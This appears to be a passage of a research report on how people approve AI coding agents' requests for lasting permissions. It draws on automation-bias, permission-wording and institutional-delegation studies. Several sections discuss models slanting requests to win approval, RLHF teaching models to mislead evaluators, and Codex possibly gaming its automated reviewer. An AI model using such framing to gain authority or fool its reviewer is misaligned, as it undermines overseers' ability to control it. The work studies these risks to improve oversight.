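Results from working clinics look similar. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Of these, 67 appeared in the final notes, and clinicians kept out the other 48, or 42%. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious harm that investigators attributed to the system. Overall results can evidently be acceptable even when clinicians let through more than half of the harmful advice,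 at least if such advice is uncommon and the system also gives useful advice.

### People who reject good advice

Other experiments have found that people rely too little on automated advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, combined results from over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy videos. In most of the settings, the simulated AI was right about 80% of the time. When it disagreed with a participant's diagnosis, the participant kept that diagnosis 72% of the time. Participants ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, though the advice still raised average accuracy by a few percentage points.

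Participants gave way in 13% of disagreements over knee scans and 44% of those over spinal X-rays, so the average of 28% may not hold for any particular job.

Timing probably explains part of the contrast with the radiologists who read mammograms. Cabitza and colleagues had participants record their own diagnosis before seeing the machine's, which gave them a judgment to defend. The radiologists saw the machine's suggestion while they were judging the image. A user answering a Codex prompt is closer to the radiologists, because she reads the proposed rule before thinking about what it should be.

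People may also gain little from an adviser that performs better than they do. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. According to Sánchez, the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected its good suggestions, or they may have asked it the wrong questions, since they had to consult it as a chatbot and did not receive a finished proposal. A later trial of GPT-4 in patient-care tasks, mentioned in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a modest improvement.

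Specialists in a randomised trial with real patients also showed no sign of copying a language model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier given a specialist's notes did barely better than chance at identifying whether the specialist had received the chatbot's assessment. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This counts against the idea that professionals adopt whatever a model writes. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle errors, because specialists who agreed with a mostly correct assessment would write much the same notes with or without it.

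These results suggest that automation bias varies with the approver and the question. A professional may be too stubborn when she already has a view and too compliant when the question is unfamiliar. Both faults make her worse at telling good proposals from bad ones, and a change that only made her refuse more often would correct the compliance but worsen the stubbornness.

### Accountability, training and warnings

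Making people answerable for the result seems to reduce automation bias. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* summarises flight simulator experiments in which people showed less of this bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Goddard and colleagues also list accountability among the measures that reduce it. The effect presumably depends on what people have to answer for, since an employee whose manager asks only why the work is late has a reason to approve more proposals.

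In the simulators, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. This does not necessarily count against the EU AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, because the Act requires them to confirm it separately. The crews decided jointly, and two people who talk first can easily share a mistake.

The evidence on training is mixed. In the same flight study, participants who had been taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who had not. But Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's errors. This may be partly because the flight instructions addressed a particular habit and told people what to do about it, while AI literacy covers much more.

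Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested whether a simple warning makes people less likely to follow an AI system's mistakes. Volunteers classified images of tissue samples for a fictional disease with the help of an AI system that repeatedly made the same type of mistake. In the first experiment, people who read that the system was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its mistakes than people who read that it was right 80% of the time. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias also helped.

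In the third experiment, such a warning gave some protection, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who classified the images alone. The task was easy enough that they didn't need the help. Similarly, a user who would have written a sensible permission rule herself could accept a worse one because it is already there, even with a warning next to it.

### From actions to authority

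None of these experiments asked anyone to approve a lasting expansion of a system's authority. That decision differs from approving an action in several ways, some of which should make people better at it and others worse.

Systems propose expansions of their authority less often than they ask for approval of single commands, which should help people judge those proposals. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and someone who sees a proposed rule once a week has less opportunity to develop a habit of approving. But this advantage shrinks when the proposal looks like a routine request, as when Codex offers a saved rule in the prompt for a single command.

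Most expansions of authority can also wait, which gives approvers more time to think. This should improve their judgment, since time pressure made Olson and Sarter's pilots miss more conflicts. It mainly helps people like the policy owner in Silverlock's design, who considers a wider template after the job has ended, but a user whose push has just failed may be as rushed as a pilot during descent.

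People judge a proposal less well when no correct answer is available at the time. A radiologist can, at least in principle, find the right category in the image, but a user judging a rule for future uploads has nothing comparable to examine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. It also reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. Approvers will therefore probably defer more on expansions of a system's authority than on single actions.

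A user can answer part of the question immediately, though, by working out whether a prefix is broader than today's job requires. To do that, she has to look for what the rule allows beyond her immediate purpose, which is the kind of check the pilots did worst. This finding seems the most likely of those here to apply to standing permissions, because they always cover more than the case that prompted them.

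People asked to approve more authority for a system also tend to lack a view of their own, which makes them more likely to defer to it. The doctors who resisted the machine had already made a diagnosis, but few users have decided how much authority a coding agent should have before it asks for more. However, users who are unsure can refuse and leave the present limit in place, if they can put up with the unfinished job. The doctors had no such default, because they still had to diagnose the patient.

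The harm from a bad expansion of authority usually comes later, and the delay mostly makes errors harder to catch. Olson notes that a pilot may enter navigation data before takeoff that takes effect only hours into the flight. People are less likely to detect a mistake as the delay grows, partly because they forget what they expected the system to do. On long flights, a relief crew may be monitoring the results of somebody else's input. A saved rule can sit unused for months, and by the time it causes damage, the person who approved it may have forgotten it or left. The delay also leaves time to revoke the permission, but this helps only if somebody reviews it.

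Finally, a coding agent gains authority when a user saves a rule it proposed, whereas diagnostic software gains none when a doctor accepts its reading. People might examine a request for authority more sceptically, but the medical experiments can't test this. The only hint comes from Kaber's six students and suggests the opposite, since they seemed more willing to listen when the computer suggested handing work over to it.

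## How the wording and layout of a request affect approval

A user who has not decided how much authority a coding agent should have will probably base part of that decision on the request itself. In Codex, the model writes part of the request, and OpenAI's instructions tell it to include a short question for the user. The version of the instructions that daniel-oai edited in February 2026 gives the example "Do you want to download and install dependencies for this project?"

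Dependencies are packages of other people's code that a program needs. The question is accurate, but a user who has asked for a working program will almost always want these packages, whether or not the command has to leave the sandbox. Codex treats her "yes" as consent to run the command without the usual limits, even though it shows only that she wants the packages.

daniel-oai's test case was a small program in the language Rust with a single dependency. Suppose the model asks to run `cargo build`, which downloads the dependency and compiles the program, and also proposes a saved rule for those two words. A more neutral request might read:

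> This request is for Codex to run `cargo build` outside the sandbox. The command needs the network to download one package. It could also change files outside this project, and the package may run its own code during the build. If you save the rule, every later command that starts with `cargo build` will run outside the sandbox, in all your projects, until you delete the rule.

The user still reads about the benefit in this version, but also learns which limit the command would cross and how widely the rule would apply. In the original, the words "for this project" are accurate for the command but not for the rule, which would cover all her work.

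The original question hides nothing from an expert, because the prompt also shows the command and the proposed prefix. The rewrite mostly saves the user from working out what they imply. But it is several times as long, and someone who sees dozens of prompts a day may stop reading it. It also isn't perfectly neutral, because it says that a package may run its own code but omits how rarely this causes harm.

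Other instructions for Codex, such as those in the code change *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*, call for a one-sentence reason instead of a question. This seems slightly better, because it is hard to explain why a command needs permission without mentioning the obstacle.

The closest experiments on such wording come from mobile phones, where apps must ask before using a person's location, camera or files. The developer writes the reason in advance, so an app is a proposer only in a loose sense. But these permissions usually last, so they are more like a saved rule than approval for a single `git push`.

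### Reasons and reassurances

In 2014, Tan and colleagues tested whether people approve more requests when the developer gives a reason. According to Xu's lecture slides on the experiment, *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, 568 participants approved 74% of requests with a reason and 66% without one. The researchers also invented an app called Party Planner and wrote 14 reasons for its requests. Participants rated some reasons more highly than others, but approval rates did not differ significantly between reasons.

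If that result holds generally, a developer gains by giving a reason and has little incentive to give a good one.

A later experiment, *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021), found a bigger difference. The 473 participants used mock-ups of 30 phone apps. Each app requested a permission either at launch or when it needed it, with or without a reason. People approved 74% of requests made at launch without a reason and 92% of those made at the moment of need with one. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of approval by 2.73, and waiting for the moment of need multiplied them by 1.48.

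These reasons described what the app would do with the permission, so participants may have learned something useful from them, and they reported feeling better informed. But when Elbitar and colleagues asked participants to recall the reason, only 49% of the answers were correct. Inattention does not explain the whole effect, because the effect persisted among people who could recall at least one reason.

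The timing result matters for Codex because its model usually requests permission just after the sandbox has blocked something. The user can then see what the permission is for, but she also has an unfinished job. Both would raise approval, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The largest of these studies found that giving a reason had no effect. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, showed 2,579 Android users in the United States location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app. Some participants saw requests without a reason. Others saw a detailed reason, an uninformative one ("Your location is needed for app functionality"), or a detailed one that also mentioned advertising. The wallpaper app had no need for location, so its requests most deserved refusal.

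| Reason in the wallpaper app's request | Share of participants who refused |
| --- | --- |
| none | 40.9% |
| detailed | 43.8% |
| uninformative | 43.9% |
| detailed, with advertising mentioned | 42.1% |

After the final request, only 32% of participants could identify the reason they had just seen. Reasons had no measurable effect on that group's choices either.

Smith and Jain (2027), in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, report the same finding from an experiment with the same number of participants. It appears to be the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. They also surveyed 323 app developers, many of whom expected that more users would grant access if apps had to give a reason.

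Layout may explain why reasons mattered in the 2021 study but not in the 2026 one. In the 2021 mock-ups, the reason appeared in a separate window before the request, whereas Berke and Johnson put it inside the request, where people could easily skip it. Their three apps were also familiar types. Most people know why a ride-sharing app needs their location, and only 2.4% refused it. A reason may matter more when people can't guess the purpose, as with an unfamiliar command from a coding agent. Both studies used imaginary or mock apps, so neither shows what people do when their own data is at stake.

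Particular phrases can still affect approval. Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025), in *The Power of Words*, collected reasons from popular Android apps and recombined their parts into 320 versions. Each of 960 participants then accepted or refused four requests. Every request included a reason, so the experiment compares wordings and can't measure the effect of giving a reason.

The baseline was a vague, impersonal sentence such as "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly." The percentages below are converted from the reported odds for a typical participant.

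| Change to the baseline | Effect on the odds of approval | Approximate approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no change | | 64% |
| adding a promise not to collect or transfer personal data | × 1.43 | 72% |
| adding a reminder that the user can change permissions at any time | × 1.28 | 69% |
| giving a specific purpose | × 1.12, possibly chance | 66% |
| writing "We would like" in place of the impersonal wording | × 0.71 | 56% |

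The promise had the largest positive effect, although participants could not check it. Elbitar and colleagues advise developers to include it only when it is true, and acknowledge that dishonest developers could exploit their results. They suspect that the polite wording lowered approval because it made the permission sound optional. If so, the less polite versions made it less clear that users could refuse.

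The reminder is harder to object to, because users really can change their permissions. But other research that Elbitar and colleagues cite indicates that users rarely do. A coding agent could truthfully tell its user that she can delete the rule for `git push` whenever she likes. She might then approve a rule she would otherwise have refused, and never look at it again. The reminder only makes sense for standing permissions, because approving a single push leaves no rule to delete.

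People's sense of being informed is also a poor guide to whether they are. Participants felt better informed when a request included a sentence referring them to the app's privacy policy, even though the sentence contained no link and no information about the permission. A company that evaluated its prompts by asking users whether they felt informed could choose that sentence.

### Buttons, defaults and narrower options

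App developers also choose the layout of the screens on which they give their reasons. In the 428 screens that Elbitar and colleagues examined, 54% had only one button, which usually led to the permission request. In 19%, the button for going ahead stood out more than the button for declining. Only 3% offered an alternative, such as typing in a location by hand. An app can't force approval this way, because Android then displays its own dialog, which includes a way to refuse. Similarly, in Codex the model writes the question, but the surrounding program provides the possible answers.

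The layout of a website's consent notice can affect how many visitors agree to tracking. Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, showed different consent notices to 40 people during their normal browsing. Moving the button for refusing everything off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran a much larger field experiment on a German website and concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to tracking by outside companies if the site preselected nothing. Where sites preselect agreement and most visitors leave it in place, the consent rate is therefore very weak evidence of what visitors want.

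These effects are large, but tracking may be a special case because most people have little to gain from it. The usual reference for the typical size of such effects is *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), in which Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of defaults, wording and other changes in how people encounter a choice. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is fairly substantial. Maier and colleagues replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) that successful experiments are more likely to be published. After they corrected for this, the average fell to 0.04, and the data were compatible with no average effect.

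The correction applies to the average of very different interventions, so some of them may still work well. Elbitar and colleagues registered their 2025 study in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely, and the unverifiable promise they tested had an effect of roughly 0.2 on the same scale. That effect is not negligible, but it is too small to turn a determined refusal into approval. It does not seem possible to predict the effect of a particular Codex prompt from such an average, so the prompt would have to be tested.

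The options a request offers may matter more than its wording. Android's location dialog puts "approximate" and "precise" side by side, and Berke and Johnson preselected neither. Among people who allowed access, 91% chose precise location for the ride-sharing app, which works better with it, but only 29% did so for the news app, which doesn't need it. The same people who couldn't remember a reason were good at choosing how much access to give when they could see both options.

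Participants were worse at refusing altogether. About 57% gave the wallpaper app some form of location access. If the wallpaper app's requests count as bad and the ride-sharing app's as good, participants' discrimination was 0.429 − 0.024, or about 0.41. This is slightly better than the 0.34 for the nurses and physicians who judged a language model's recommendations, though the app question was probably easier.

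Berke and Johnson tested only the side-by-side layout, so their results don't show how much it contributed to the sensible choices. On iPhones, precise location is the default and the approximate option is a small switch in the corner of the dialog. An experiment that randomly assigned people to one of these two layouts would measure the effect.

Codex lets the user choose among several durations for an approval but gives her less choice about its breadth. Suppose she is willing to let `cargo build` run outside the sandbox in this project for the next month, but not in every project indefinitely. The saved rule is too broad for her, and a single approval is too narrow. She could write a narrower rule by hand, but few people will do that in the middle of a job. In the school-budget model, the official gained because voters could not amend his proposal. A missing option can have the same effect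 here, even if nobody left it out on purpose.

People who draft requests can also misjudge how much they are asking for. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), a study of app developers and users, reports that developers sometimes requested several permissions because they were confused about what each one covered or what other companies' code required. Yet most users, and many developers, believed that granting a permission was the user's choice and responsibility. Users may therefore take responsibility for permissions that the developer requested by mistake.

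### Whether explanations improve judgment

One way to fix a vague request is to explain it more fully. Researchers have tested explanations mostly with systems that recommend an answer to a question, so their results concern single judgments, not lasting authority. Haag (2026) combined many such experiments in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. (XAI, or explainable AI, refers to methods that show people why a system produced an output.) People performed better with an AI's advice and an explanation than with no help. But in comparisons covering 7,706 participants, adding an explanation improved performance only slightly over the advice alone.

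Even that small gain may be overstated, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger improvements. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

An explanation could make people more willing to follow both good and bad advice while leaving their average performance unchanged. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested for this pattern. In the study, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with advice from an AI system designed to be wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the system's answer.

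Over the 12 tasks, participants switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to the system's correct one only 0.6 times. Those who found the system's reasoning clear tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with following more of its wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues suggest that an explanation can act more as "a persuasive cue" than as a means of correction.

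The randomised comparison shows a weaker effect than this suggests. Matschak and colleagues could randomly assign people to see explanations, but not to find the system clear or competent. Seeing explanations had a correlation of 0.105 with harmful changes of answer and 0.039 with helpful ones. In a sample of 200, either could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore suggests a plausible way that explanations might mislead people, but doesn't establish that these explanations did.

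The effect of an explanation in an agent's request probably depends largely on what it explains. Explaining why the model proposed running `cargo build` helps the user understand the model's plan, but it doesn't directly help her judge the saved rule, which will also cover builds unrelated to that plan. A persuasive explanation of the current need could even distract her from those other builds.

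### How slant can arise without intent

A model can write a slanted request without having more authority as a goal. Trębacz and colleagues observe that the main Codex agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. They do not say that OpenAI rewards the model for winning approvals, but rewarding it for finishing tasks could have some of the same effect, since a refusal often leaves the task unfinished.

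Suppose users approve a model's requests at the rates found in Elbitar and colleagues' experiment, accepting 64 of 100 requests in the plain wording and 72 of 100 similar requests that promise the data will stay private. If each approval earns a reward, training will make the promise more common, whether or not it is true. A developer who compares two prompts and keeps the one that users approve more often is making the same selection by hand, and may believe that the chosen prompt is clearer.

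The best-known experiment on this kind of learning has not held up well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long texts and write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people with limited time accepted more of their wrong answers. In 2025, other researchers examined the code and attributed much of the result to bugs. After fixing the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, so the mechanism remains plausible, but this experiment can't show how strong it is.

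There is better evidence that training can make models more persuasive but less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' statements less accurate.

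A model has far more room to persuade in a political conversation than in a one-sentence request, and these researchers deliberately made models persuasive. None of the experiments described here varied the wording of a permission request written by an AI agent, so the size of the risk for coding agents is still largely guesswork.

The same pressure exists when the approver is another model. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts by Codex to game its automatic reviewer, and their software halts a run after repeated denials. The halt matters because each denial comes with a reason. The reason helps Codex find a safer way to do the work, which it does in more than half of cases, but could also help it find a description that the reviewer will accept.

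In *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, a change to the Codex code, Cunningham kept the agent's justification inside the structured description of the action but stopped the program from also passing it to the reviewer as free text. Cunningham does not explain why, but removing the repetition seems sensible because a reviewer that reads the agent's argument twice might give it more weight.

### Telling information from steering

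Every request needs some wording and layout, so framing is unavoidable and should be judged by how it affects the approver's decisions. Framing informs her if it helps her tell good requests from bad ones, and steers her if it makes her more likely to approve, or more likely to refuse, regardless of whether the request deserves it.

An experimenter can test this by writing two versions of each request, some justified and some not, and randomly assigning the versions to users. The figures below are invented to illustrate possible results. The last column uses the formula from the off-switch example, in which 70% of requests are good.

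| Wording | Good requests refused | Bad requests refused | Discrimination | Value of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plain | 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| reassuring | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| describes the rule's scope | 20% | 60% | 0.40 | 3.2 |

An experimenter who measured only approval would prefer the reassuring wording to the plain one, and might rank it above the description of scope, which gets fewer approvals overall. The reassuring wording has a slightly higher value than the plain one because these users were refusing many good requests. Steering can therefore help when most requests are good, but it would do damage if the system began to make worse ones, and the users would be no better at noticing the change.

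A true and relevant statement can still fail to inform a decision. Some participants in Berke and Johnson's study read that a wallpaper app would use their location for advertising, which is a good reason to refuse. The refusal rate was 42.1% with that disclosure and 43.8% with the detailed reason that didn't mention advertising. The disclosure might have been legally adequate, but it had no measurable effect on the decision.

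Few organisations will run an experiment for every prompt, but they can imagine a bad version of the request and check whether the wording would have to change. The question about installing dependencies would fit both a harmless package and a malicious one, and any app can promise to keep data private, whether or not it does. By contrast, a list of the commands a rule would allow has to change when the rule becomes broader, provided the model can't leave out the risky ones.

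The rule format in OpenAI's Codex can already hold such a list, because a rule can include examples of commands that should and should not match it, which serve as tests. A prompt for the `git push` rule could show that `git push --force origin main` would run without asking. The surrounding program would have to pick the examples, because the model might choose only mild ones.

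## Requests for more authority in regulators, boards, the European Union and hospitals

Coding agents have not been proposing lasting permissions for long enough to leave much of a record, but some organisations have done something similar for decades. Boeing carries out safety checks under powers that a US regulator has delegated to it, and chief executives take proposals to company boards. The European Commission can propose powers that the EU's treaties left out, and trainee doctors progress from supervised to unsupervised work. None of these matches a coding agent exactly, but in each case one can ask who proposes a change, who grants it, what the approver can find out without the proposer's help, how often the approver refuses, and whether anyone ever takes the authority back.

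### Boeing and its regulator

A new airliner design needs a type certificate, and each aircraft built to that design needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for both. It can delegate much of the work to a unit of the manufacturer's own employees, who check on the FAA's behalf whether the aircraft meet the rules. Boeing has such a unit and pays its members.

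The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives practical reasons why the FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers' employees: they know their products in detail, the FAA has limited staff, and regulators in other countries delegate too. The FAA was supposed to delegate work on well-understood or low-risk designs and stay directly involved in new or safety-critical ones.

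The FAA approves a design through certification plans, each of which it can keep or delegate. The House committee cites counts for the 737 MAX from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 plans (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

The share was not unusual. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The counts also don't show who suggested each transfer, so they are not evidence that Boeing persuaded the FAA to transfer the plans one by one.

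According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the plans the FAA delegated included the flight-control and stabilizer plans that covered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It did so repeatedly on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

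Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS but gave the agency little reason to look closely at it. As early as 2013, Boeing decided to present the software as a modification of existing controls, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* (2020). This suited its aim of limiting new pilot training. The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify which changes from earlier models were significant. Gates's *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (2021) quotes the inspector general's finding that Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant and that the FAA therefore did not focus on it.

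Boeing designed MCAS for extreme manoeuvres and later expanded it to work at lower speeds in normal flight. The FAA's test pilots knew about this change in the summer of 2016, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings to other FAA staff while playing down its importance. But key FAA personnel who had to judge whether the change was safe did not adequately understand when MCAS would activate, or how dangerous it could be if it activated wrongly several times in one flight.

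Closer reading might not have helped the FAA much. After the first crash, FAA staff examined the information Boeing had provided and concluded that an independent reviewer of the safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, while Boeing's delegated unit had 1,500. Closer reading might not have helped the surveillance court much either, because the applicant supplied the facts in the Carter Page applications.

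The employees in that unit knew more than the FAA did, but they were poorly placed to act on what they knew. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House committee found several cases in which they did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had raised their concerns inside Boeing.

The FAA's own experts sometimes did object. They made safety recommendations about a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787, another Boeing airliner, but senior FAA managers acted against that advice. Well-informed experts on the approver's side are of limited use if their superiors can approve the request anyway.

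The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and others have judged the system more favorably. According to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*, a panel of outside experts concluded that certification was effective and opposed any attempt to "systematically dismantle" delegation. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. That clears them of breaking the rules but makes the process look worse, because following it allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft without fully understanding one of its flight controls.

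### How Boeing lost authority and regained it

The FAA has also taken authority away from Boeing. In November 2019 it stopped Boeing's unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787. Separately, the FAA itself decided whether Boeing's redesign of MCAS complied with the rules, as HSToday reports.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) describes the first attempt to let Boeing's unit issue the certificates again. In August 2023, FAA officials who oversaw Boeing formally asked their superiors in the agency to allow it. The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved.

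However, the inspector general's staff fitted a trend line to the 737 inspections and found that the average number of issues per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three extra issues per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. The FAA had carried out only three such inspections of the 787 before the request, far too few to show a trend.

A rising count could mean better inspectors rather than worse aircraft, and the FAA had no agreed way to tell which. It told the inspector general that it had criteria for returning the authority, but could not produce them. The managers behind the request also didn't know that colleagues were still investigating allegations of pressure on Boeing's unit, although a reorganisation five months earlier had put both groups under the same management.

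The managers' one good argument was that Boeing had made changes to protect its inspectors from pressure, and the FAA could not tell whether these worked until the inspectors were doing the job again. Any approver faces a similar difficulty, because nobody can observe how well a system uses authority it doesn't have.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight, before senior officials had decided on the request to return the authority. The request went no further at that point, so the episode doesn't show whether senior officials would have caught the problems. The inspector general recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria before returning the authority, and the FAA agreed.

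In September 2025 the FAA began a better test, in which Boeing and government inspectors took weekly turns making the final checks. In July 2026 the FAA said the two sides had made similar findings, and that Boeing could issue the airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from the following week (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

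This evidence is much better than an official's impression, since Boeing and the FAA were inspecting the same kinds of aircraft in the same months. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA could compare their findings with its own, and the comparison could not reveal faults that both sides missed. Pressure on Boeing's inspectors might also return now that there are no alternate weeks of FAA inspections to compare with theirs. The FAA still oversees the factories, and says its inspectors can now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

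### Company boards

Boards of directors are a looser comparison, because much of what they approve is a single decision, such as a lease, rather than a lasting change in what the chief executive may do. The annual budget comes closest to such a change, because it authorises management to spend money for a year without seeking approval for each purchase.

Board meetings are usually private, but *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses a year of complete minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. For each of 2,459 items, the paper records whether the board made a decision, how many options it had, and whether it followed the chief executive.

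| What happened | How often |
| --- | --- |
| the board had more than one option to choose from | 1% of decisions |
| the board fully rejected management's proposal | 0.9% of decisions |
| the board partly departed from it | 1.5% of decisions |
| the directors did not vote unanimously | 3.3% of decisions |
| the board asked for further information or an update | 8% of issues |
| the board took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of issues |

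Directors departed from management's proposal in about one in forty decisions. They asked for more information roughly three times as often, though that figure includes items that required no decision. The votes alone understate how active these boards were, because in 63% of meetings the board asked for information, took an initiative, or voted differently from what the chief executive wanted.

Some directors also dropped their objections before the vote. At two of the companies, directors thought the chief executive's proposed budget needed large cuts. One board sent the budget back. At the other, the chief executive replied that he regarded the board's intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his original budget, so the minutes record agreement.

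The chief executive could also keep a matter from coming to a vote. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, its chief executive kept the board informed about the negotiations, but he chose the new partner himself and announced the choice as an update. Two meetings later, the directors had to approve only the legal paperwork, after the most consequential part of the decision had been made.

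The directors themselves seem to have wanted single options, although in the theory of agenda setting an official who writes the only proposal gains a great deal. Some directors did ask for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say which one it preferred. When a board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, which would have changed the company's financial results dramatically, the directors refused and told the parties to agree on one. They chose only after the dispute had gone on for months.

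Giving approvers several options is therefore a weaker safeguard if they would rather not choose. The phone users who chose sensibly between precise and approximate location had an easier task because they could understand both options at a glance.

Boards fully or partly rejected 4.5% of proposals about personnel and benefits but only 1% of those about business matters. Directors may be more alert when managers could benefit personally, or they may find a salary easier to judge than an investment. The study can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't measure how well boards tell good proposals from bad ones, because nobody classified the proposals that way.

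Withdrawing authority usually means replacing the person who holds it. During the year, four of the eleven companies had replaced their chief executive or were doing so. In at least two cases the board had forced the departure, although it could have looked voluntary from outside. One of these executives had been reporting figures on the company's operations to the board but stopped as they got worse. The directors took many months to agree that he was the wrong person. Some of them then told him so, but the company's public statement thanked him for his contribution.

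These boards may be more compliant than most. Ministers appointed the directors, reappointment did not depend on results, and most directors received only $185 to $350 a meeting. The minutes also leave out private conversations in which the chief executive may have dropped a proposal or won directors over. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach still think their findings apply more widely because, in interviews, directors of large listed companies describe a similar reluctance to confront the chief executive.

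### Powers that the EU's treaties left out

The European Union has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty. Unlike a state, it cannot decide the extent of its own powers, an ability that German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. A coding agent that could edit its own permissions file would have a similar ability.

Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the closest the EU treaties come to such a power. It applies when the EU needs to act to achieve one of the treaties' objectives, within the policies they define, but the treaties have not given it the power to do so. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may then propose a measure. The measure takes effect only if the European Parliament consents and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then adopts it unanimously.

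Under the formal rules, few proposers face a stricter approver than the Commission does. Any government can block the measure by voting against it, but not by abstaining. The Council can also amend the Commission's proposal, so the Commission cannot make a take-it-or-leave-it offer like the one a school superintendent makes to voters. And governments have their own lawyers and civil servants, who can work out what a proposal means without the Commission's help.

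The article's predecessor, Article 235 of the 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community, also required unanimity, but governments still approved a great deal under it. They used it little until October 1972, when their leaders met in Paris and agreed to make the widest possible use of the treaties, including Article 235. They then relied on it to enter new fields, such as regional aid and environmental protection. In 1979 they used it to adopt a directive protecting wild birds, although the treaty did not then mention the environment.

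In *The Transformation of Europe* (1991), the legal scholar Joseph Weiler argued that the European Community's institutions came to read Article 235 so broadly that it was hard to find an activity it did not cover. Neither the article's wording nor its voting rule had changed. Any of the nine governments could have blocked the birds directive, but none wanted to.

Governments held the veto, but national parliaments could also lose power. A minister who votes for a measure in Brussels can help make law that would have needed parliament's approval at home. Unanimity protects each government from being outvoted, but it does not protect parliaments when the Commission and all the governments want the same expansion.

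The German Federal Constitutional Court raised this problem in its 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave Article 352 its present form. The older article covered only action connected with the common market, while the new one covers almost everything in the treaties. The court reasoned that governments could use the new article to change the substance of the treaties without the parliamentary approval that a treaty change requires. It therefore held that Germany's representative may agree to a measure under Article 352 only after both chambers of the German parliament have approved it by law.

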